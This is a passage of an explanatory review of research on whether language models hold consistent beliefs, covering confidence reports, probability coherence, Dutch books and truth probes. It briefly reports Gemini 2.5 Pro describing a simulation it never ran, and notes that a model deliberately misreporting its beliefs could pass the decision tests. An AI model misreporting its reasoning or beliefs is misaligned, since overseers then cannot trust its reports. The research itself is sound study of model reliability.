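Models' stated confidence was almost useless for identifying wrong answers. Wu and colleagues say that models often claimed nearly 100% confidence in wrong answers, and if a model always gives the same figure, its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Comparing repeated answers worked much better. Most of the gain came from repetition alone, and the irrelevant sentence added between 1 and 8 percentage points.

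There were exceptions to these averages. On the statistics questions, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence scored 59%, compared with 52% for agreement across contexts. The main models were fairly old, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama 3, so newer ones may report their confidence more accurately. Asking for confidence also takes far less computation than collecting 60 answers.

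The confidence scores estimated whether an answer was correct, and agreement across contexts can't guarantee correctness either. Wu and colleagues found questions that models kept getting wrong in the same way, giving the same answer each time. But the comparison shows that an outsider can learn something about a model's reliability just by counting and comparing its answers, and that the model's own estimate usually doesn't convey this information.

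### Vouching for all of one's beliefs

No study found so far tests whether models can accurately judge how consistent their beliefs are as a whole, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who asked models how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. A model that does this contradicts what it said earlier in the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would do so 0% of the time in every subject, but it did abandon correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others. The average behaviour of other models predicted this variation better than Llama's own answers did, with a correlation of 0.37.

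Models predicted their own behaviour better when researchers gave them a record of their past behaviour, but the record helped an outside model more. Across the tests with such a record, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the same models' behaviour from the same records, reached 0.28, so the models had no apparent advantage in predicting themselves.

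*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models the same 119 positions on several occasions and recorded how often each model's answers changed. The average was 13%, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Researchers could test self-judgment directly by asking each model to estimate its own rate and checking whether the more stable models give lower estimates. They would also have to ask the models about one another, as Blandfort and Pawar did, because a Claude model might give a low estimate only because it knows that Claude models tend to be stable. A fuller test would need related questions as well as repeated ones.

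The question "Are all your beliefs consistent?" is harder to test, because researchers would need both consistent and inconsistent models to measure how strongly a "yes" indicates consistency. Lin and colleagues found contradictions in every model they tested, even on simple questions about dates, places and family relationships. Researchers could show that a "yes" from one of these models was false, but they couldn't measure how much more often a consistent model would say "yes".

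## What repeated questioning shows

Comparing a model's answers to related questions has exposed many contradictions. When the answers are consistent, the result is harder to interpret, especially if the model could read its earlier answers.

### How the checks work

Every check starts from a rule that the answers should obey. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) applied three such rules to forecasts. The table shows example answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, which received each question in a separate conversation.

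| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a question should not change the probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll from that conflict reaching four figures before 2027: 10% |
| An event and its negation should add up to 100% | China blockading or quarantining Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China not doing so: 88% |
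| A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one | Nvidia's share price closing below $150 on any day in 2026: 80% | It closing below $140 on any day in 2026: 90% |

The second pair adds up to 123%. The third breaks the rule because any price below $140 is also below $150.

That last rule is the probabilistic version of an implication check, like the one Ward and colleagues ran using statements about birds and blackbirds. They also tested the contrapositive (if all birds have wings, then something without wings is not a bird). Larger models tended to pass somewhat more often, but the most coherent model they tested was the early model Claude 1.2. Other checks combine several probabilities or compare a stated probability with a bet.

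"Self-consistency" also often refers to a method of choosing an answer, in which the user samples many answers to one question and keeps the most common. If 12 of 20 samples give 1902 as Lúcio Costa's birth year and 8 give 1907, the method returns 1902. It discards the disagreement and never compares answers to different questions. A second vote on Costa's age in 1936 could still return 29, which contradicts the first result. This is why majority voting improved consistency so little in the case-file experiment by Salla and colleagues.

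Repeated sampling can check consistency if the tester keeps the answers that disagree. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes a test in which models were given the same question many times and their answers were checked for contradictions. It used questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The leading models rarely gave contradictory answers. Models that researchers had trained further on a narrow task often did, for example on introspection and AI safety. Safety researchers use many such models to study particular flaws, so findings from them may not apply to ordinary chatbots. The test also didn't compare answers to different questions.

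### Why incoherent probabilities guarantee a loss

Gemini's answers about Nvidia show what is wrong with breaking the rules of probability. Suppose someone treats each probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Gemini should then be willing to buy a "below $140" ticket for 90 cents and sell a "below $150" ticket for 80 cents. These trades cost it 10 cents overall, and what happens next depends on the lowest closing price of the year:

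| Lowest closing price | Gemini collects | Gemini pays out | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 or more | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| $140 to $149.99 | $0 | $1 | −$1.10 |
| Below $140 | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |

Gemini loses money in every case. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In general, if a model gives event *j* the probability *q*ⱼ, and *s*ⱼ is the number of tickets it buys (negative if it sells), its total gain is

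Σ *s*ⱼ (1ⱼ − *q*ⱼ),

where 1ⱼ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, *s* is +1 for "below $140" and −1 for "below $150". The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that someone can choose bets that make this total negative in every outcome if and only if the probabilities are incoherent.

This result can be applied without placing any bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a program to search for the best possible set of bets against a model and treats the guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next range up, and 81.67% for either, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. By staking a third of a unit on each of the three events, a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 units.

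The profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Here it is 1.1 percentage points. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third, each by that amount, removes the inconsistency, and no other correction has a smaller maximum change. The program considers all the events together, so it detects inconsistencies that comparing pairs would miss. But it covers only the events the tester asked about, and adding events can only raise the measure or leave it unchanged.

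### Answers from separate conversations

Filbry and colleagues took their questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. They wrote ten scenarios for each of the three rules. Each rewording or negation scenario had two questions, and each scenario about broader and narrower events had six, such as whether Nvidia would close below $150, $140 and so on down to $100. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newer open model Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that does not reason before answering.

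Each model first answered every question in a separate conversation. For almost every combination of model and rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. The researchers then asked all the questions in each scenario in a single conversation, with the earlier questions and answers visible. All three models did much better. Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma in one.

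The high rates for separate conversations partly reflect strict scoring. Any deviation counted, so a pair adding up to 101% failed just like the pair adding up to 123%. Six probabilities form 15 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order failed the whole scenario. The temperature was 0.7, so some violations may have come from random sampling. To find out how many, a tester would have to ask the same question twice in identical words and count how often the answers differ.

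Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. One question asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and its partner asked whether they would "strike down" those restrictions. Gemini gave 30% for "block" and 35% for "strike down". A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so the two answers could reasonably differ, but "strike down" should have had the lower probability.

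Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that random variation explains only part of models' incoherence. They gave models 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events the next day, each in a separate session. The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. When asked each question five times, it gave the same answer every time for 95% of them. Averaging its answers made it only slightly more coherent, so most of its incoherence came from stable answers that were inconsistent with each other.

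However, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were on average only 0.2 percentage points from a coherent set, compared with about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the worst model. A test that counted every deviation would have failed GPT-OSS-120B for many errors too small to matter to most users. GPT-OSS-120B also did better than newer and generally stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers used each provider's default reasoning setting, so some of these models may have reasoned less than they could have.

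Harder sets of questions produced more incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when some questions concerned two stocks together, such as the chance that both would fall sharply. Irrelevant remarks also made it less coherent. Adding "my gut says the probability is around 70%" to each user question caused some of the largest violations, plausibly because the remark pulled every answer towards 70%. If it raises the probabilities given for both an event and its negation, they will add up to more than 100%.

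### Why agreement within one conversation proves less

A model that can read its earlier answers can make new ones fit them. Suppose Gemini says in one conversation that a blockade of Taiwan has a probability of 35%. If the user then asks about the chance of no blockade, Gemini only has to subtract 35 from 100 to get 65%. In another conversation, the user asks about no blockade first, and Gemini says 88%, then gives 12% for a blockade. Each conversation is coherent, but the two probabilities for a blockade differ by 23 percentage points.

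Agreement within a conversation therefore shows that the model can apply the rule, but not that it had matching beliefs before the conversation began. Based on their results, Filbry and colleagues similarly think the models know the elementary rules of probability but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. They suggest giving AI systems that do research a written record of their beliefs to carry from one conversation to the next.

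Some philosophers hold that the believer is a single conversation. If they are right, a tester should measure whether the model's answers within one conversation agree with each other. That agreement is a poor guide only to what the model will tell other users.

Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern on a larger set of events. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one question, the incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would cause. Asking about each event together with its negation also helped. But asking about pairs of events with a looser logical connection made the answers less coherent, so asking more questions at once isn't enough. The prompt apparently has to include the events that constrain one another.

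In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, one answer per line, so that it could read its earlier answers. A believer that learns nothing new should have no systematic tendency to change its probabilities, but the model's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers before levelling off. Most of the shift disappeared when the researchers started the list with five answers that the model had given independently. They suggest that the list summarises how uncertain the model is, and that the model then relies on this summary. If so, the later answers agree partly because the model copies the pattern of its earlier ones.

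Guessing games raise the same problem. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of twenty questions in which the model must secretly choose an item from a list and answer yes-or-no questions about it. If two answers contradict each other, the model has not kept to one choice. But a model could give answers that all fit a penguin without having chosen one, because it only has to make each answer compatible with its earlier answers.

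#### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models change their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. The model was the guesser in a version of twenty questions, and after each answer it stated how likely each candidate animal was to fit all the answers so far. The researchers used the model's own judgements about single questions, such as how likely a penguin is to get a "yes" to "Does it swim?", to calculate what these probabilities should have been. If the model gives a penguin a probability of 0.9 for one answer and 0.8 for another, the penguin should score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 before the scores of all the animals are scaled to add up to 1.

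Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon departed from these calculations. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. It made the single judgements in separate contexts, so it could not have copied them. A model's judgements can therefore agree across contexts on some subjects. That penguins swim is a settled fact, which the model probably learned from many texts, while the forecasting questions had no known answer.

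In a second environment, the models had to identify invented proteins from measurements, and the prompt stated all the relevant probabilities. In one example, the correct probability for one protein was 96.7%. Gemma gave 64.3% when it answered immediately and exactly 96.7% when it reasoned first. On a harder version that is impossible to solve exactly by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running a simulation, although it could not run one, and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it gave 27%. These tests measure how well a model calculates from numbers in the prompt, so they provide little evidence about its standing beliefs. However, Gemini's description of a simulation it had not run is another example of a model misreporting how it reached an answer.

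Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested updating across separate contexts. For two possibilities *c*₁ and *c*₂ and a piece of evidence *x*, Bayes' rule requires that

log [P(*c*₁|*x*) / P(*c*₂|*x*)] − log [P(*c*₁) / P(*c*₂)] = log [P(*x*|*c*₁) / P(*x*|*c*₂)].

The left side is how much the model's preference for *c*₁ over *c*₂ changes after it reads the evidence. The right side is how much more strongly the model expects that evidence if *c*₁ is true than if *c*₂ is true. In one example, the two possibilities are that someone's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the person prefers reading social observers.

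Across the models listed by size, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.48 to 0.74, and larger models generally had higher correlations. But a high correlation doesn't require the two sides to be equal. Suppose a model starts with equal odds and rates the evidence as four times as likely from an Austen reader. It should then put Austen at 80%. A model that always moved half as far as it should, measured in log-odds, would stop at 67%, yet its correlation would be 1. On average, the models tested moved less than half the required amount. They were also small, with at most about 14 billion weights, and had only been pre-trained, so the results may not apply to today's chatbots.

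### One hidden number behind many answers

The best evidence that a model's stated beliefs can be informative comes from Smolin and Wilder. They asked whether an observer could predict a model's answers to many questions about a case by assuming that they all came from a single degree of belief.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

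Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to state how likely the event was, as a number, in words or as a range. In the other 13, it had to make a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The rest came in matched groups of three, and a model that maximises its average payoff should make the same decision throughout a group. For example, one prompt tells the model to screen a patient "if the probability is at least 33.3%", another offers a bet that gains two points or loses one, and a third states that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one. In all three, the model should act when the probability exceeds one in three.

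Smolin and Wilder call the hidden degree of belief *z*, a number between 0 and 1 for each case. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assume that

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0,

where *a*ⱼ = 1 means "yes" and logit(*z*) = log(*z* / (1 − *z*)). The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ describe the prompt and stay the same for every case, so only *z* varies from patient to patient. Requiring βⱼ to be positive means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If α is 0 and β is 4, for example, a belief of 0.6 gives an 84% chance of "yes" and a belief of 0.4 gives 16%. The larger β is, the more the model behaves as if it had a sharp cut-off. The stated probability is a noisy reading of the same number and equals *z* on average.

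After estimating α and β from some of the cases, the researchers tested predictions on new ones. They inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases that got different answers. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. Predictions for the best models also stayed accurate in a domain not used to estimate α and β.

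They then tried predicting the other answers from the stated probability alone. For the best models, this improved on guessing by more than 90% as much as using all the other answers together did. An observer can therefore learn nearly as much about how one of these models will act on a case from one direct question as from 15. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less useful, and their decisions also depended on the wording. These models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form.

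This is a substantial reason to ask models what they believe. But the question is about the patient, so the model can answer it through transparency, by considering the patient's age and blood pressure rather than itself. The answers may also fit together because every prompt contains the same description of the patient. A model that formed a new judgement each time would still tend to give a 70-year-old with diabetes a higher probability than a healthy 25-year-old, and to recommend screening more often for the older patient.

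A model's answers depend on its own reasoning as well as on the description of the case. In the experiment where two models wrote several stretches of reasoning about each case, about half of the variation in answers to a single case depended on which stretch the model had already written. Answers given after one stretch generally predicted other answers after the same stretch better than they predicted answers after a different one, though even those predictions were better than guessing. A stated probability is therefore a better guide to what the model will do in the same conversation than in another one.

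The study did not test whether beliefs about different matters are consistent with one another, because each case had its own *z* and the researchers never compared these values. For example, in one of their Werewolf games, two werewolves remain among seven living players, and the model plays someone who knows they are not a werewolf. The probabilities it gives the other six players should therefore add up to exactly 2. If it gave each of them 0.6, the total would be 3.6. Its votes, bets and reports could still all be perfectly consistent with 0.6 for every player, so Smolin and Wilder's method would not detect the error.

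### Stated beliefs and actions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a stated probability contains everything that guides a model's decision. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them with it. If the stated probability includes everything the model has worked out about the patients, those it diagnosed and those it didn't should have the disease equally often. If the diagnosed patients have it more often, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out.

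The researchers gave four models diagnostic tasks on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In separate contexts, they asked each model for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some information about the true condition that the stated probabilities lacked. Using the decision as well as the stated probability to predict who was ill reduced the error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model.

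These results conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they first appear to. If a stated probability is a noisy reading of a hidden belief, a decision is a second noisy reading, and an observer normally learns more from two readings than from one. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test using the belief they inferred from all 16 answers, the most capable models' decisions added little information. Both studies therefore support treating a strong model's stated probability as a good but incomplete summary of what it will act on.

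Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6, the result was compatible with no movement between some levels, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, decisions sometimes moved the wrong way. Passing both tests would show only that a nearly rational believer with the stated probabilities could have made the same decisions. The researchers acknowledge that a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass.

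A separate test checked whether the models' stated probabilities followed the rules of probability. If half of all patients exercise, and a model gives a disease a 20% chance in those who do and 50% in those who don't, its estimate for a patient whose exercise habits are unknown should be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%. The language models' estimates usually differed from such averages by more than those of statistical models trained on patient data. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even if they are inconsistent with each other.

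Tests using bets have given mixed results. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, by Pal and colleagues (2025), tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pal and colleagues found that well-calibrated confidence does not necessarily lead to consistent actions. For example, a model could be right about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence and still refuse every bet on them.

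Some of the mismatch in older models arose because they didn't understand the bet. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o offered even odds on 55% of its own answers to questions about causes, and on 81% when the prompt was shorter. Even odds imply a confidence of 50%, but the model apparently didn't know what the odds meant. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports clearer results from a small trial. Models judged other models' work on 100 maths and logic questions and bet an invented currency on their judgements. They were right about 99% of the time when they bet at least 40,000 coins and 74% when they bet fewer than 1,000. The size of a bet can therefore provide information about a model's confidence that a plain "yes" or "no" doesn't.

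### Whether agreement is a sign of truth

A model that gives the same right answer every time can still change it when the prompt changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. After they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt favoured that answer.

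Xu and colleagues thought that a fact would be more secure if the model also knew related facts, such as the rest of Viana's career. They collected about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts and defined a score

S = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/m),

where *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same figures for the *m* related questions. A model that always gets the main question right and gets two related ones right 100% and 25% of the time scores 1 × √0.25 = 0.5.

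The researchers then compared facts with high and low scores, using only main questions that the model had always answered correctly. When simulated speakers gave misleading information, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% on the highest-scoring 35% of facts, depending on the model, and by 23% to 29% on the lowest-scoring 35%. Knowing the surrounding facts therefore seems to protect a correct answer, although a subject's being well known might explain both the surrounding knowledge and the resistance to misleading information.

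The score counts only correct answers, so this doesn't show that agreement indicates truth. A model with a detailed, perfectly consistent but false biography of Viana would score zero, and a tester can't calculate the score without already knowing the answers. Xu and colleagues also trained a model to keep newly learned facts when shown misleading material. Its average accuracy under pressure was 61%, compared with 33% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They warn that someone could use the same training to make false beliefs harder to correct.

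An old objection to coherentism is that many incompatible systems of belief are equally consistent. Suppose a model answers ten logically unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of ten mountains is over 4,000 metres high. All 1,024 (2^10) possible sets of answers are consistent, but only one is entirely true. Probabilities have the same problem. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly coherent, and nobody can construct a Dutch book against them, but they will lose nearly every bet they make.

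Yet coherence and accuracy often go together. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by each, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Coherence may help accuracy, since incoherent probabilities always contain some avoidable error. But better reasoning could also improve both without one causing the other. The models also differed little in accuracy, and some may have seen the stock returns in training. Even a strong correlation across models doesn't show which of a single model's answers are true.

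Agreement between two answers is stronger evidence that they are right when the model's errors on them are independent. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time about a person's birth year and, independently, 80% of the time about their age in 1936, and that two wrong answers match by chance one time in ten. Both answers will be right 64% of the time, and both will be wrong but match 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4% of the time. If the answers match, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.64 / 0.644, or about 99%. But if the model works out both answers from one remembered birth year, they will always match, and the chance that they are right stays at 80%.

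Real models probably fall between these extremes. Wu and colleagues found that stable answers are more often correct, while Mancoridis and Hitzig found, using medical questions, that models can persist in mistakes they share. A tester can make agreement more informative by choosing questions that the model is likely to answer from different sources, though it is hard to know from outside which sources it uses.

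Training could weaken the link between agreement and truth. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models for coherent probabilities, using the guaranteed betting profit as a penalty. The penalty is easy to calculate because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. For the same reason, the forecaster who expects every share to rise by 150% would incur no penalty, so developers would have to reward accuracy as well.

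## What probes of internal activity show

A tester who compares a model's answers can't see what produced them. Researchers have therefore trained probes to estimate from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. With a reliable probe, a tester could score thousands of statements and check whether the scores are consistent with each other, without relying on anything the model writes. But the scores also depend on how the researchers trained the probe, and some training methods produce consistent scores regardless of what the model believes.

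### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Surat is located in India" (true) and "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic" (false). They run each statement through the model and record one layer's activations at the last token, where attention has gathered information from the earlier words. Each recording is a list of several thousand numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions.

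One of the simplest probes averages the points for the true statements, μ⁺, and those for the false ones, μ⁻, and takes the direction from one average to the other, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. For a new statement with activations *a*, it outputs the probability

*p* = σ(α + β θ·*a*),

where θ·*a* measures how far the new point lies in the "true" direction, and σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers choose α and β to fit the labelled statements. Suppose a recording had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0), so only the first number matters. With α = −4 and β = 1, a new statement at (2.5, 7) gets σ(1), or 73%.

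A probe might learn to predict what the model is about to write instead of what it treats as true, because the two coincide on easy questions. To prevent this, Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, added training examples in which they told the model to answer every question "Yes", or every question "No". In those examples the model's next word no longer indicated the truth, so the probe had to rely on a different signal.

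A probe could also produce a pattern that the model doesn't have. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe then ranked a true statement about animals above a false one 50% to 58% of the time, little better than guessing. With the real weights, all four did so every time. The model's training had therefore created the difference that the probes detected, though this doesn't show that the difference is a belief.

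### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know. In 2022 Collin Burns and co-authors proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. The method takes many statements, each paired with its negation, and searches for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two statements in each pair probabilities adding up to 1. The probabilities should add up to 1 even when nobody knows which statement is true, as with whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

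If the probe gives a statement the probability *p*⁺ and its negation *p*⁻, training minimises the average of

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand term adds a penalty, which in that case is 0.25 per pair. The total penalty is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards near-certainty even where the model is unsure, so the probe's outputs are not the model's degrees of belief.

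The formula doesn't refer to truth. A probe that gives 0.01 to a statement and 0.99 to its negation gets the same score as one that does the reverse, so the researchers still have to work out which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gave 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one would score perfectly on the formula but be correct about half the time.

Burns and co-authors rescaled the activations to hide which sentences contained a "not". When the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, an early open model, some of their probes detected the negations anyway. The probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Herrmann and Levinstein later explained why this is hard to fix in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A probe can also satisfy the formula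 by detecting any of many properties other than truth, such as being something that most Westerners believe.

A probe trained so that its outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1 can't show whether the model's beliefs obey that rule, because the training selects the probe for this property. Training could find such a probe even in a model with contradictory beliefs, as long as something in the activations reverses when a sentence gains a "not". Trying the probe on new statements doesn't solve the problem, because a probe that only detects "not" will pass there as well. A fairer test would use a rule that played no part in training, such as that "A and B" is never more probable than "A".

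Probes trained on labelled statements have a milder form of this problem. True statements never contradict one another, so the labels are consistent, and a probe that reproduced them perfectly would look consistent even if the model's own answers were not. Kaiser and Enderby also dropped training questions that the model was unlikely to answer correctly. This is sensible for finding a truth direction, but it can hide contradictions. If a model answered "Yes" to both "Is it true that Istanbul is in Ghana?" and "Is it true that Istanbul is not in Ghana?", the filter would remove the first question and leave no contradiction in the training data.

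### Four standards for an internal belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained on labeled statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained such probes on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and reported high accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something other than truth that matched it on the original statements.

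Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief. Two of these are accuracy and coherence. Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right about things the model ought to know. This can't be enough, because researchers can test it only on settled facts, and those facts don't distinguish a representation of "true" from one of "true and easy to verify online". Coherence means that the readings roughly obey logic and probability, survive rewording, and extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". Contrast-consistent search showed that things other than belief can also meet this standard.

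Uniformity means that the same way of reading a model's internal activity works across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this partly as a practical requirement, since a tester who needs a new probe for every subject can't test subjects where the truth is unknown. They cite some evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found different truth directions even for statements about cities and the negations of those statements.

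To meet the use criterion, the representation should help determine what the model writes. A researcher can test this by changing the representation. For example, they might ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was apparently using that representation. The test is harder to apply in general because a model's output also depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

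Coherence is a reasonable standard for judging whether a probe measures beliefs, but it complicates the question of consistency. If a probe's readings conflict, a researcher can conclude either that the model has conflicting beliefs or that the probe isn't measuring beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein allow some incoherence, as people do with each other, but they set no limit on it, so a defender of the model can blame every conflict on the probe.

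Bao and colleagues suspected that the failure on negations lay in the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on the negated versions. They counted a probe as successful on a topic if it ranked true negations above false ones more than 50% of the time:

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
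| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From the chat version of Llama 2 13B onwards, the kind of probe made little difference. This supports the view that the choice of model matters more than the choice of probe, at least among better models. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three topics.

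The threshold for success was very low, though, at 50%. A probe that guessed would exceed it on about three of the six topics by chance, so exceeding it on four is unremarkable. Exceeding it on all six would happen by chance about one time in 64, if the topics are independent.

The test compares negations only with other negations, so even a perfect result would not show that the readings are coherent. Suppose a probe gives every true affirmative statement 0.9 and every false one 0.3, and gives every true negation 0.8 and every false one 0.6. It ranks true statements above false ones within each group, but it gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" 0.6. These add up to 1.5, whereas coherent probabilities would add up to 1.

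### How coherent the readings are

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested coherence directly. The researchers tested 12 open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. For each statement, their probe divides 100% between "true", "false" and "neither". They trained it to recognize "neither" using sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A statement counts as a belief if "true" gets the largest share.

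The researchers also trained a probe on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*", such as "Given Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway". In the logic they used, this sentence is "neither" if *x* is false, and otherwise has the same status as *P*. Its "true" share therefore can't be larger than *P*'s, or smaller by more than the probability that *x* is false. If "Oslo is in Norway" has a "true" share of 90%, and "Paris is in France" has a 1% chance of being false, the combined sentence's "true" share must be between 89% and 90%. A similar limit applies to its "false" share.

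In every combination of model and subject, the readings were exactly coherent for at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements, though most pairs were fairly close. Dies and colleagues calculated the smallest adjustment that would make each pair coherent, measured as the root mean square of the changes to its nine probabilities. For a typical model, this was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words.

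The test's strictness probably explains most of the gap between these results. When the permitted range is only one percentage point wide, a reading that is off by two points will usually fall outside it. The 0.21% is therefore very weak evidence about whether the models hold seriously conflicting beliefs, and the distances are more informative.

Some of the remaining distance from coherence comes from the probe. When Dies and colleagues switched to the simple probe based on averages, readings from the same models were further from coherence. They point out that this probe isn't designed to produce calibrated three-way probabilities. They treat all their readings as estimates of how strongly the activations support a statement, not as direct observations of a model's degrees of belief.

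Some of the distance may also come from the models themselves. The typical distance was about four times as large for words as for cities, although the method was the same, so models might have less coherent beliefs about what words mean. But word definitions are also more ambiguous, which could make the probe less accurate, and the distances alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Small distances are also not strong evidence that the models are coherent. The researchers trained the probe for combined sentences on labels that follow the same logic as the test, so some of the measured coherence may come from that training. They also tested only two statements at a time, which can miss a contradiction among three or more.

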